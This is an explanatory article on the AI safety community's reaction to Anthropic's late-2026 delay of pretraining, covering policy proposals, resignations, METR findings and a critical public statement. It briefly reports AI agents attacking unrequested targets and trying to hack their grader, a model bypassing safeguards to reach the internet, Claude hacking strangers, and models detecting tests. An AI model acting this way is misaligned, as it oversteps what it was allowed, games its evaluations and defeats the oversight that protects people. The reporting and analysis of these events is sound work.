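# How the AI safety community received Anthropic's delay of pretraining to January 2027

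## What did Anthropic announce on 30 November 2026?

Anthropic is an American AI company that makes the Claude models. On 30 November 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said it needed the time to improve its security and the model's alignment. Anthropic had gone public eleven days earlier and faced growing criticism from the AI safety community. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) describes that community as one the company "once counted as its closest ally".

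### Basic terms

A language model such as Claude is a very large mathematical function, and its **model weights** are the numbers that determine what the function does. **Pretraining** is the first and largest stage in setting those numbers. The weights start out random. The model predicts what comes next in a stretch of text, and an algorithm compares the prediction with the real text and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. This process repeats across a vast body of data. For a frontier model, one at or near the highest existing level of capability, pretraining can occupy a large data centre for weeks or months. The resulting model can continue a text but is a poor assistant, so developers refine it in later stages such as reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that scored well.

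Someone who steals a model's weights can remove the safeguards and run the copy anywhere without having to train it, and the developer cannot recall it. Better security might therefore have to come before pretraining, not just before release, because a capable model can sit on a company's servers for months before any customer uses it.

**Alignment** is how far a model's aims and behaviour match what its developers and users intend. The failure most people had in mind in late 2026 was an attack by a group of OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), his first essay on the subject, describes how the agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the system that graded their work.

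**Recursive self-improvement** (RSI) is the use of AI models to build more capable successors. Amodei treats it as a matter of degree, in a passage that Lifland (2026) quotes in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. In the mild form, AI companies have for years used models to write code for filtering data or to speed up calculations on their chips. In the extreme form, which Amodei calls "full RSI", a model would build its successor, and that successor the next, with no human intervening or understanding what was happening. He thinks that AI cannot do this yet but may be able to soon, and that any company would be wrong to try. The milder kind already has measurable effects. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before, and its researchers attributed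 much of the gain to help from AI, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

The **AI safety community** is the loose group of researchers, policy advocates and campaigners who work to prevent catastrophic harm from advanced AI. It has no spokesman, so statements about how "the community" reacted are shorthand for what particular people wrote. Some of them work at non-profits such as METR or the AI Futures Project, Lifland's forecasting group. Others write newsletters or post on the forum LessWrong, often under pseudonyms. Many work at the AI companies themselves. One is Evan Hubinger, a safety lead at Anthropic, who wrote in September that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10%, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*. There is therefore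 no clear division between the company and its critics, and part of the argument over the delay is among former colleagues and friends.

### From the September essay to the November one

In the September essay, Amodei argued that AI companies should slow the growth of their models' capabilities so that safety work could keep up. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that a more capable swarm of agents, as badly aligned as the one that attacked Hugging Face, could do catastrophic damage. He proposed three steps: outside evaluators inside every frontier company, common safety standards and limits on pace among companies in democratic countries, and an attempt at coordination with authoritarian governments. Anthropic immediately committed to the evaluators and left the other two steps to joint action.

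He calls this **pacing**, and added that it "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". The term was already in use in July, when he and senior researchers from OpenAI, Meta and Google DeepMind signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". According to Fortune (2026), they asked for government help in building the tools to slow AI development if that ever became necessary.

Amodei opens Part 2 by defending Anthropic's reason for existing. He calls the company's strategy a **race to the top**, in which a safety-minded company at the frontier shows that careful practices are workable, and competition for staff and customers then pushes rivals to copy them. In recruitment, for example, when a candidate chooses Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks that person to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become more interested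 in the practice. He concedes that Anthropic influences its rivals most when it leads, but that leading also accelerates the field.

Amodei sets out a framework for legislation, then lists first steps Anthropic has voluntarily taken towards following it before any law requires it to. The delay in pretraining is one of these steps.

### The terms of the delay

The passage on pretraining is a single paragraph in an essay of more than 4,000 words. StanislavKrym reproduced it the same day in a short LessWrong post, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026). In the passage, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had "recently decided" to require a higher standard of alignment and security for its next generation of models than it had at the time, and had therefore delayed pretraining. The main purpose was to gain time to protect the model's weights better against theft and to improve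 the model's alignment.

Amodei was therefore reporting a decision already in force. If the delay is exactly six weeks and pretraining now starts in January, the original start date was 20 November or later. The announced delay was "at least" six weeks, however, so the original date could have been earlier. Amodei did not name the model, and Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, notes that the company has given no public date for the start of pretraining or for a launch.

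January is also only the earliest month in which pretraining could start. Amodei wrote that Anthropic would extend the delay if it was "not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January". *Anthropic delays next AI model for safety work* (IANS, 2026) and *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) both highlighted this condition. Anthropic itself decides whether its progress is satisfactory.

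Amodei called six weeks "very substantial", because only a few months usually separate the leading American companies from one another, and their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds six to twelve months. He also insisted that no safety or security incident, or credible concern about one, had prompted the decision. By contrast, OpenAI had delayed training of its most powerful models in September after an internal model bypassed its safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet, as Lotz (2026) recalled in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*.

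### What else Anthropic said it was doing

The largest of the other measures is a transfer of staff. Rojas reports that in recent months Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical employees to alignment and security work "for the indefinite future", and that it was now moving more than 100 others from pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference (running finished models) to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. Those teams advance capabilities, and moving people off them could matter more than the delay because it can keep slowing capabilities work after pretraining begins.

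*Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that the company had fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems and built computing clusters with tightly restricted access, to make its models harder to steal. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how serious the issues were. Gangwar also lists risk assessments for internal training, intended to guard against full recursive self-improvement (RSI). Anthropic has also begun working with the **embedded evaluators** promised in September, who are outside assessors with roughly the same access as employees.

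Anthropic also announced a **waiting period** before it uses a new model to make later models more capable. For the first 14 days after it finishes training a model that "advances the frontier of capabilities", the company will not apply that model to research aimed at improving the capabilities of future models. Häggström (2026) reproduces Amodei's wording in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. Under this wording, Anthropic can still use the new model for alignment research, or for anything else that does not help make future models more capable. According to IANS, Anthropic wants its researchers to have a chance to study each new model before anyone uses it to help build the next one.

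Amodei described the 14-day waiting period as an experiment and a "first small step", and said it could lengthen over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving* (2026). Unlike the one-time delay in pretraining, the waiting period would apply to every qualifying model while the experiment lasts.

### The five principles for legislation

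Most of the essay's policy content is an outline for a federal law on frontier AI, built on five principles.

1. **Risk assessments.** A company would have to assess the risks, including those of alignment, monitoring and security, each time it began training a new frontier model or using one internally. It would also have to disclose serious incidents publicly.
2. **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies, or outside organisations that they license, would put frontier models through mandatory tests.
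3. **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier company would have to admit assessors who could check whether its safety practices were adequate and worked as described.
4. **A speed limit to prevent full RSI.** The law would impose a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and a qualified agency could lengthen it substantially.
5. **Pacing the frontier.** In a phrase that ABC News quotes, this means blocking models that reach certain capability thresholds "without corresponding improvements in safety and security". The block could fall on training as well as on deployment.

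The first four principles apply to activity inside the company, which is their main difference from product regulation. A rule that covered only commercial releases would miss the period when a developer is already using a powerful new model to build the next one. Amodei therefore wants government to be able to stop internal training and use, as well as sales, when the risk to the public is unacceptable. Government would have to follow a defined administrative process meant to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions.

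Anthropic's 14-day waiting period and the legal one both bar the use of a new model to make later ones more capable. The legal one would be four to six times as long and bind every frontier company, and an outside agency would control its length. Anthropic has adopted only the 14-day period.

Amodei also took a position on preemption, or whether a federal law should stop states from passing their own. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes him as saying that any federal bill should be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling" and that states should be free to go further in most areas. Complying with the new rules would not shield a company from lawsuits over harm caused by its lack of reasonable care.

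### The delay, the hold on releases and the halt that did not happen

Several news outlets misreported the delay in pretraining as a delay in a release. Fortune ran Nolan's story under a headline about a pause on the "release" of the next model, and CyberScoop summarised Johnson's story as a six-week delay to a release. The model does not exist yet, Anthropic had announced no launch date for it, and starting pretraining six weeks late does not necessarily delay the release by six weeks.

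The mix-up is understandable, because Amodei disclosed a hold on releasing already-trained models in the same essay. According to Rojas, the company paused general release of new frontier models until it had better misuse classifiers, which detect and block dangerous requests. The pause was meant to stop customers from doing harm with a finished model, whereas the delay in pretraining is mainly about theft and alignment. Anthropic also limited the full internal deployment of one frontier model while it did more testing.

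Reports differ on when Anthropic paused launches. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) lists paused launches among steps the company had taken, while CNN's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) leads with the pause as current news. Whatever its dates, the pause did not stop all product releases that autumn, since Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November.

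Anthropic did not halt research as a whole, though the word "pause" can also suggest that. Many campaigners have used it in that sense since a 2023 open letter called for a pause on giant AI experiments. Amodei wrote in the same essay that stopping or pausing AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable". In a footnote that Rojas cites, he added that smaller-scale internal research and development was continuing, which would let Anthropic make up "some (but far from all) of the delay". Customers kept access to every Claude model already on sale.

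## Why had many safety researchers already turned against Anthropic?

Anthropic's founders came from the community that later turned against it. Seven former OpenAI employees, led by the siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei, started the company in 2021. In *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026), several former employees say the group left mainly because they thought OpenAI's leaders did not take safety seriously enough and could not be trusted with such a powerful technology. Some added that Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, did not get on. Anthropic had a safety team before it had a product, and most of its early staff came from the AI safety community. Many also came from effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that uses evidence and reason to work out how to do the most good. Its members came to rank AI among humanity's most neglected risks.

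By November 2026 Anthropic had more than 5,000 employees. Its stock market flotation on 19 November, the largest ever, raised over $81 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in *AISN #86*. Three former employees and two other people familiar with the company told Nolan that it had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew. This growth doesn't prove that standards fell, but it does mean that people who joined for reasons other than safety now far outnumber the founding group, and that the company has to consider the interests of outside shareholders.

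The harshest judgement in Nolan's report comes from Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher who co-founded Guidelight AI Standards, a group that sets safety benchmarks for AI companies. He said Anthropic was "absolutely not the voice of the AI safety community", and that many researchers he knew thought it was the company most likely "to get everyone killed". Adler was describing only people he knows, and nobody has polled the field. But the view is understandable, because anyone who thinks that no company can yet control a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than people at almost everything) will worry most about whichever company seems likely to build one first, however conscientious its staff.

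An Anthropic spokesperson told Nolan that the company remained true to its vision and had sought to show that "it's possible to build AI carefully and succeed commercially", so that AI companies would compete on safety. This restates the race-to-the-top argument but doesn't address Adler's claim about where the race leads.

Some of the discontent began before the autumn. Mrinank Sharma, the head of safeguards research, left in February 2026, the same month Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. But in his resignation letter, published in *Why I Left Anthropic*, Sharma thanked his colleagues and listed things about the company that had inspired him. Safety researchers broke openly with Anthropic between September and November.

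### Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon had spent three years on pretraining research, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. On 8 September, Pacific time, he announced on X that he had resigned. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives".

The thread had more than 115 million views by the next day, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) put the figure at 169 million by 13 September, 28 times the audience for Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI. The thread drew interest partly because Coxon had worked at Anthropic. Several researchers had quit AI companies with public warnings before, but Fortune (2026) noted that most of that criticism had been directed at OpenAI and that Anthropic had largely avoided it.

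Coxon said that the people building AI earnestly think it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that executives tone this down for the press but admit their fear in private. He wrote that many OpenAI staff carried on because they had not absorbed what was at stake. Anthropic's staff understood the stakes well, he wrote, but carried on because they believed that nobody else would act responsibly, so they had to build the technology first.

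He rejected this argument on two grounds. First, he objected to who was making the decision, calling entry into the race a "hubristic gamble" that should not start from "a private company's Slack". Second, he argued that rushing through alignment makes sense only for someone extraordinarily confident that there is no better course, and he thought there might be one. In his view, the attack on Hugging Face had made pacing agreements between American companies more viable, though preventing a global race might take measures with greater downsides, such as a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities.

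I think the second reason matters most, because it is where Coxon and his former colleagues disagree. If rivals will continue whatever Anthropic does, stopping only removes the most careful competitor, but if they can agree to slow down together, racing gives up the better option. Coxon was optimistic about coordination, but he offered little evidence beyond the effect of one frightening incident.

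Coxon told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he worried about the future because people under pressure to race "have to cut corners" or skip steps in overseeing their models. He said that what sometimes felt like excessive paranoia about OpenAI and China helped staff justify pushing ahead. He also said that models could now detect when someone was testing them, and called this a daily fact of the work. Tests therefore become less reliable when companies need them most, since a model that detects a test may behave well only until it ends.

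This is slightly at odds with his opening charge that Anthropic was not acting responsibly. The two are compatible if the irresponsible act was joining the race, rather than any particular lapse along the way. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, reads him similarly, noting that he did not call the safety work fake but thought it inadequate given the pressure on it. The researcher had been at Anthropic for only four months, so he could not say much about how the company had behaved over the years.

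Coxon's sincerity is harder to doubt. Anthropic's employees must stay six months before they own any of their shares, and Coxon told Axios that he left two months short of that, so he had nothing to gain from a higher Anthropic valuation. He still owned equity in OpenAI, but his criticism covered OpenAI too.

Senior people at Anthropic mostly agreed with Coxon. Hubinger, its alignment science lead, wrote the next day that "Jacob is correct here". Stanciuc quotes Hubinger as adding that Anthropic was trying its best, but that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" and that the company was not clearly on track to get one. paddo reports that colleagues called Coxon's account "broadly accurate", and quotes Amodei as saying he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him".

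Before the resignation, Amodei and his co-founder Jared Kaplan had already joined more than 1,000 AI workers in backing an international effort to develop ways of slowing frontier AI, according to City AM's *Anthropic researcher quits as colleague warns AI could 'kill all humans'*. In the days after the resignation, the heads of several frontier companies called for a slowdown, which drew even more public attention to the risk, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in *AISN #81*.

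paddo drew an uncomfortable conclusion from all this agreement: if the chief executive accepts the whistleblower's account, the two never disagreed about the facts. They disagreed about what someone who believes those facts should do. Further candour from Anthropic about the danger was therefore unlikely to win over people who shared Coxon's view. They already believed that the company was frightened, and wanted to know why it kept going.

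### The leaked draft bill

In mid-October the press obtained a draft federal AI safety law that Anthropic had written and given to a few congressional offices. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, said policymakers had asked to see what the company's published proposals would look like as legislation. He said the draft left out some things Anthropic wanted, partly because ideas such as those in Amodei's September essay were too new to put into legal language.

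Critics objected most to preemption. States had by then passed the strongest American AI safety rules, so replacing them with a weaker federal law could leave the country less protected than before. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) judged the draft stronger in some ways and weaker in others than the Frontier Act, a rival bill. He did not think the draft was clearly better than passing nothing, given how much state law it would have displaced.

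Cimino answered that Anthropic had said since 2024 that Congress should override the states only narrowly, and only in exchange for a very strong national standard. The draft kept a role for states in child protection, whistleblower laws and common-law liability. He promised to revise it so that states could also set standards for independent evaluators and regulate a company's capacity to shut down a model. Mowshowitz (2026) reproduces this answer and disputes it point by point in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Mowshowitz thought the promised revision was better than standing by the text but still unacceptable, since the draft was not the very strong standard that Anthropic had set as its condition.

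They disagreed more sharply about how the government could block a dangerous model. Under the draft, the Commerce Department would ask a federal court to block a model that had dangerous capabilities and insufficient safeguards, and an independent evaluator's assessment would support the request. Cimino compared this to how courts handle urgent workplace hazards or chemical risks. He said the power to halt a model is large, so courts should apply a meaningful standard before granting it, but not one so high that nobody could use the power.

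Mowshowitz replied that workplace and chemical hazards are ordinary dangers whose harms a regulator can weigh against benefits, whereas a mistake with frontier AI might be impossible to undo. He argued that the government should therefore be able to take the model down first and argue afterwards. He added that the analogy did not support Cimino anyway, because under workplace safety law the government can get a temporary restraining order without first notifying the other side. He also worried that the AI company would choose the evaluator, and that this evaluator would probably be the government's only source of information from inside the company.

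I think Mowshowitz has the better argument here. Officials might abuse a power to shut models down, and he says he takes that risk seriously. But a court can correct a wrongful shutdown within weeks, while it may have no remedy for a shutdown that came too late. The White House had already forced Anthropic's flagship models offline in June (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic's AI safety paradox*), so without a fast procedure in law, the government could still have acted fast but would have had to improvise.

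Cimino conceded most on the level of risk at which the rules would begin to apply. The draft had copied its thresholds from existing California law, and he agreed that it was probably time to look at them again. Mowshowitz acknowledged that these thresholds had always been a compromise between worried people, who wanted them lower, and industry, which wanted them higher. But he argued that the bargaining position had improved since the Hugging Face attack, and that Anthropic was still offering terms from before then.

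He also rejected the idea that a draft is only a draft, writing that whoever circulates a bill is understood to be asking for what it contains. Anthropic was still offering this bill in September, the month Amodei published his first essay on pacing. The timing probably bothered people who had read that essay as a change of heart more than any single clause in the bill did. In his essay of 30 November, which used the phrase "floor rather than a ceiling", Amodei moved much closer to the critics on preemption.

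### Calvin's nine items and Amodei's defence

Nathan Calvin, chief strategy officer of the advocacy group Encode AI, wrote on 19 October that Cimino's reply was "still not really engaging with the heart" of the matter, according to *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026). He wanted to know what kind of company Anthropic now was. Mowshowitz sets out the nine things from the past year that Calvin listed as his reasons for asking.

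Four of the reasons concern speed. Anthropic had built a team to design its own chips and signed deals for $500 billion of computing power. Claude was "leading" 26% of the company's AI development tasks, and Anthropic was spending heavily on computing to accelerate its own research. Two other reasons concern its internal rules. The new version of its safety policy dropped the old pause commitments, and a second, weaker "frontier compliance framework" contained nothing binding about models in internal use.

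The remaining three reasons concern what Anthropic had told other people. In a letter to Congress that it later walked back, the company had blamed a misconfiguration, rather than misaligned goals, for incidents in which Claude hacked strangers. Someone speaking for Anthropic had also said that "you can't do safety from second place". The last reason was the draft bill, which Calvin thought set an enormously high bar for the government to block a company's systems.

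Amodei answered in person and at length on 21 October. He thanked Calvin, called his criticism constructive and honest, and said that something would be wrong if a company of Anthropic's size did not face harsh criticism nearly every day. He then gave his own list of nine decisions that he said had hurt Anthropic commercially and made AI safer.

The most substantial was Anthropic's handling of its Mythos models. Constantin reports that the company had them in February but did not release them generally until June, when it had stronger protections against their use in cyberattacks. Until then, only a small group of partners working on cyber defence had access. Amodei thought Anthropic had probably lost much of its several-month lead over rivals because of the wait. He also cited safeguards against biological weapons so strict that rivals use them as a selling point against Anthropic, and the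 company's support for SB 53, a Californian AI safety law, when such laws were unpopular. He said Anthropic had argued for a stronger version than the one that passed.

The rest of the list, as Mowshowitz summarizes it, includes a clash with the Pentagon, a refusal to sell to companies based in China, support for export controls, a policy essay, detailed safety reports and a gift of 5% of the company's stock to a public benefit fund.

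Of the items on Calvin's list, Amodei said those about chips, computing and AI-assisted research were ordinary business and older than his call for pacing. He said the changes to the safety policy were necessary for flexibility. But he said the letter, the remark and the draft bill "could have been handled better", and he took responsibility for them.

The sacrifices cited in this defence look real, and a company that cared only about money would not have made most of them. Mowshowitz, a tough critic, did not think any of the nine were secretly self-serving, though he suspected that other considerations had forced Anthropic to act in several cases. He was also pleased that Amodei had given a substantive reply.

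But most of Amodei's items show Anthropic giving up revenue or goodwill to prevent other people from misusing a finished model, while Calvin's first four are about how fast Anthropic builds the next one. Holding back Mythos protected the public from hackers for four months, but it didn't require Anthropic to stop using Mythos in its own research. A reader could accept all nine of Amodei's examples and still think Anthropic was speeding up the development it said it feared.

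"Ordinary business" is a fair reply to the charge of hypocrisy, since nobody can break a principle before announcing it, but it is only a partial defense. The deals for $500 billion of computing power remained in force after Amodei published his essay, and many of the critics object to the ordinary business of a frontier company. Amodei responds to that objection with his argument for a "race to the top".

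### METR's findings on acceleration

The evaluator METR had been checking some of Anthropic's claims more closely. Mowshowitz noted that by late October METR had questioned the methodology of one of Anthropic's reports on the risks of its own models, while affirming that the risk was low. METR's criticism went further in November.

*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, which METR published on 5 November, used internal company data to estimate how quickly Anthropic's models were improving. The doubling in speed already described comes from its comparison of the recent rate with the rate between March 2024 and October 2025. In a separate review, METR said that Anthropic's August risk report had understated this acceleration.

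The second finding could trouble people who were relaxed about the first, because if capabilities grow twice as fast, safety researchers have half as long to study each step before the next. A risk report is one of the few ways for outsiders to learn of such a speedup, so a report that understates it leaves them working to the wrong timetable. METR did not accuse Anthropic of deception, and a company can underestimate a trend in good faith, particularly one that is speeding up. Still, the error made Anthropic's position look more comfortable.

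Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that publishing it could help other developers accelerate. That concern is reasonable, and critics of the race ought to share it. But with the evidence redacted, everyone else has to take METR's word for the result.

The evaluator had access to the data, and Anthropic broadly accepted the trend its figure indicated. On 10 November, in an amended filing for its flotation, the company said it had reached the threshold that its safety policy sets for AI-accelerated progress. It said it based this on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. This was the least contentious of that autumn's episodes, but it gave fresh support to the worry in Coxon's thread that the company was already some way into the process it warned about.

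### The MisAnthropic Statement

On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a San Francisco non-profit, launched *The MisAnthropic Statement*, a three-sentence public statement against the company. The signers accuse Anthropic of racing to be first to build recursively self-improving AI, even though the company itself warns that such AI could put too much power in few hands and slip out of human control. They also accuse it of using safety branding to court investors, employees and the public while quietly weakening its safety pledges and lobbying for self-serving regulation. They conclude that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company", and call on people to resist what they see as a reckless bid for power that the company justifies in the name of the common good.

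The statement's preamble acknowledges that Anthropic's rivals are running the same race. It singles out Anthropic on the grounds that the company "uniquely portrays itself as an AI safety company" and uses that reputation to get ahead. Signers therefore only had to believe that Anthropic was less safe than people thought, not that it was more dangerous than OpenAI. Adler's acquaintances hold a considerably stronger view, ranking Anthropic as the most dangerous company of all. The statement's charge is slightly perverse, since a company could escape it by behaving the same way and promising less. But if a reputation for safety does bring in talented staff, money and political trust, then a false one does harm that an openly reckless company could not do.

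The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), the press release for the launch, describes a gap between Anthropic's branding and its conduct. CAIS supported this with three charges, which Constantin summarises in *'Not a safe AI company'* (2026).

- Anthropic warns of recursive self-improvement while presenting it to stock market investors as a core advantage.
- It weakened its safety policy in February by dropping the commitments to pause.
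- It lobbied to weaken AI safety bills.

The facts behind the first charge are hard to deny. Nolan reports that Anthropic's IPO prospectus warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" from advanced AI, so the company was selling shares in a technology that it said might be catastrophic. Whether that is a contradiction depends on whether one accepts that a careful company has to be at the frontier. The second charge is accurate, although "quietly" seems exaggerated, because Stan had listed the weakened pledge among the main events of Anthropic's year in June. Amodei had defended the change in October, again by arguing for flexibility.

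The third charge, that Anthropic "lobbied for self-serving regulation", is the most contestable. The leaked draft supports it, but Amodei says he argued for a stronger SB 53. Both can be true, because a company may support one state's law and later offer Congress a bill that would displace parts of it. The charge is a fair, if hostile, reading of the draft, but it leaves out much of what Anthropic had done on AI law.

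*Pünktlich zum Börsenstart* (Frank, 2026) reports that about 430 people had signed the statement by the evening of 19 November, and Hiscott and Hendrycks counted more than 1,000 by 24 November. The second figure comes from the organisers, since the newsletter belongs to CAIS, where Dan Hendrycks is executive director. Signatories were not necessarily AI safety researchers, because anyone could sign through a form on the website and confirm by email.

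The organisers displayed roughly 90 names on the site, many of them belonging to people who have worked on AI risk for years. They include Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, and academics such as Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Stephen Casper and David Krueger. Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of Resolution, and Gretchen Krueger, a former OpenAI researcher, also signed. These names, more than the total number of signatures, make it reasonable to speak of a break with part of the safety community.

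Others had never been Anthropic's allies. Guillaume Verdon, better known online as Beff Jezos, founded the e/acc movement, whose supporters want AI built as fast as possible. Thomas Wolf co-founded Hugging Face, which promotes openly available models, and Igor Babuschkin co-founded xAI, a competitor. The list also includes the psychologist Steven Pinker, the Nobel laureates Oliver Hart and Sheldon Glashow, three winners of the Fields Medal in mathematics, the head of the Authors Guild and a former prime minister of Nepal.

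Hendrycks presented this breadth as a strength. In a comment that Constantin quotes, he said that members of the coalition "disagree on almost everything" but all recognise the danger of a company that persuades itself that its own dominance is the greater good. He is probably right about what united them. Concern that AI is moving too fast was presumably not Verdon's reason for signing. The complaint he can share with Soares is about power and candour, and the signatures don't show support for any particular policy on how fast to build AI, or whether to build it at all.

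### The protest on the day of the flotation

The next day, while Anthropic's founders celebrated at Nasdaq in New York, more than 100 people gathered outside the company's San Francisco headquarters. Nolan reports that they demanded a ban on recursive self-improvement, and that Coxon joined them and spoke to the crowd.

The protest drew a hundred people, and its demand and one of its speakers mattered more than its size. The signers of the statement had asked the public to stop trusting Anthropic, while the protesters wanted a ban on self-improvement that would bind every company. Such a ban would be very difficult to draft, because self-improvement comes in degrees and the ban would have to specify how much is too much. If it covered the kind of acceleration that METR had measured, it would stop a large part of what frontier companies were already doing.

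Daniela Amodei joked to investors in New York that Anthropic was an unusual company and that some might call it weird. She attributed the difference largely to its "safety-first" culture. That same day, the people outside the company's San Francisco office included a man who had until recently been part of that culture.

### What the critics wanted instead

The critics in these episodes had different grievances and did not form a single movement. Calvin and Mowshowitz wanted Anthropic to behave better. They objected to particular documents and decisions, and Anthropic could answer them by changing those, as it began to do with the draft bill. Mowshowitz wrote in October that a company can be the best available alternative and still be "insufficient to meet the moment". Someone who holds that view has reason to keep arguing with Anthropic and to give it credit when it improves.

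Coxon wanted an agreement among the American companies, and perhaps a temporary ban on improving capabilities, so that the outcome would not depend on any single firm's judgement. Anthropic could not deliver this alone. Better conduct by the company might help bring it about, but could not replace it.

Other signers of the statement went further. Holly Elmore, Maxime Fournes and Joep Meindertsma lead or founded branches of PauseAI, which campaigns to halt the development of the most powerful models, and Soares has long argued that nobody should build a superintelligence with anything like present methods. They think no company should do this work, however carefully. Some may even think a careful company is worse than a careless one, because it makes the work look respectable.

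Many people in the safety community had not broken with Anthropic. Hubinger agreed with nearly everything Coxon said about the danger but continued to lead alignment science there. Coxon had decided to leave and Hubinger to stay based on the same facts, so any simple account of what the safety community thought of the company when Amodei announced the delay is unreliable.

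## How much does a six-week delay slow AI progress?

Amodei called the delay "very substantial", referring to how much of its lead Anthropic gives up to competitors. The next day, Lifland estimated how much later dangerous AI capabilities would arrive. In his group's forecasting model, starting pretraining six weeks late postpones them by a median of only two to three days.

### Six weeks as a share of a lead

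Amodei compared the delay with the gaps between companies, and by that measure "very substantial" is a fair description. If the "few months" between American developers means three, a leader that loses the full six weeks loses almost half its lead. Against a Chinese rival six to twelve months behind, it loses between 12% and 23% of its lead.

Amodei values a lead for more than commercial reasons, because under his race-to-the-top theory a company that falls behind also loses some influence over its rivals. That loss looks larger given METR's finding that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed. Six weeks of work now produce about as much improvement as twelve did before, so a six-week gap between two fast-moving companies puts their models further apart than it used to.

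Other facts make the loss look smaller. Amodei expected continuing research to recover part of the time. OpenAI had its own delay in September, and RogerDearnaley, a LessWrong user commenting under StanislavKrym's post, thought safety problems had slowed OpenAI by about the same amount. If he is right, Anthropic will end the winter about where it stood against its main competitor in the summer.

Months may be the wrong measure of America's lead over China. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026), written for the research group Forethought a month before the delay, argued that America's real advantage is having about nine times as much computing power for AI, rather than being a few months ahead in research. More chips can run more AI researchers and more experiments at once, so this advantage increasingly speeds up research as AI takes over the work. The US could then lose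 six weeks and make them up later. That would make the delay less of a sacrifice than Amodei suggested, but it would also make a longer delay easier to recover from.

### What a complete halt would cost

METR's best-known measure of AI progress, the **time horizon**, gives a rough upper limit on how much progress six weeks can bring. A model with a two-hour horizon completes about half the tasks that take a skilled person two hours. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 20 November 2026) reported that horizons on its largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a newer, harder set of tasks.

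At a doubling time of 3.6 months, time horizons grow by about 30% in six weeks (2^(1.38/3.6) ≈ 1.30), which would take a 27-hour model to about 35 hours. This is our calculation, not METR's. If every company stopped all work for six weeks, they would forgo this much growth on METR's measure. Anthropic postponed only one kind of work at one company, so the growth lost to its delay must be below 30%.

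Errors in the underlying data have fairly little effect on the 30% estimate. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's figures to account for uncertainty in how long people take on each task. METR had averaged the successful human attempts and treated the result as exact. Correcting for this changed the doubling time by less than 10% in every variation. If the 3.6-month doubling time is equally stable, the 30% estimate becomes a range of 27% to 34%.

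The horizons themselves are much less certain. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a horizon of 27 hours could be anywhere from 12 to 62. ErnestScribbler also noted that stronger people may have attempted the harder tasks, which could bias the doubling time, but this was impossible to test without more data from METR.

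A 30% longer horizon doesn't mean a model is 30% closer to being dangerous, either. Nobody knows how long a horizon AI needs before it can do AI research unaided. Forecasters have to make assumptions about this to turn progress into dates, and Lifland's group has written its assumptions down.

### How the AI Futures Model works

The AI Futures Project is best known for *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI takes over its own development during 2027. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) forecasts when AI will pass a series of milestones on the way to superintelligence, three of which matter here.

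- An **Automated Coder** is an AI so useful for programming that the leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using it.
- A **Superhuman AI Researcher** (SAR) fully automates AI research. A company would rather rely on such researchers alone than on the best human researchers in the world working without AI.
- A **Top-Expert-Dominating AI** (TED-AI) is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks, and could automate nearly all white-collar work.

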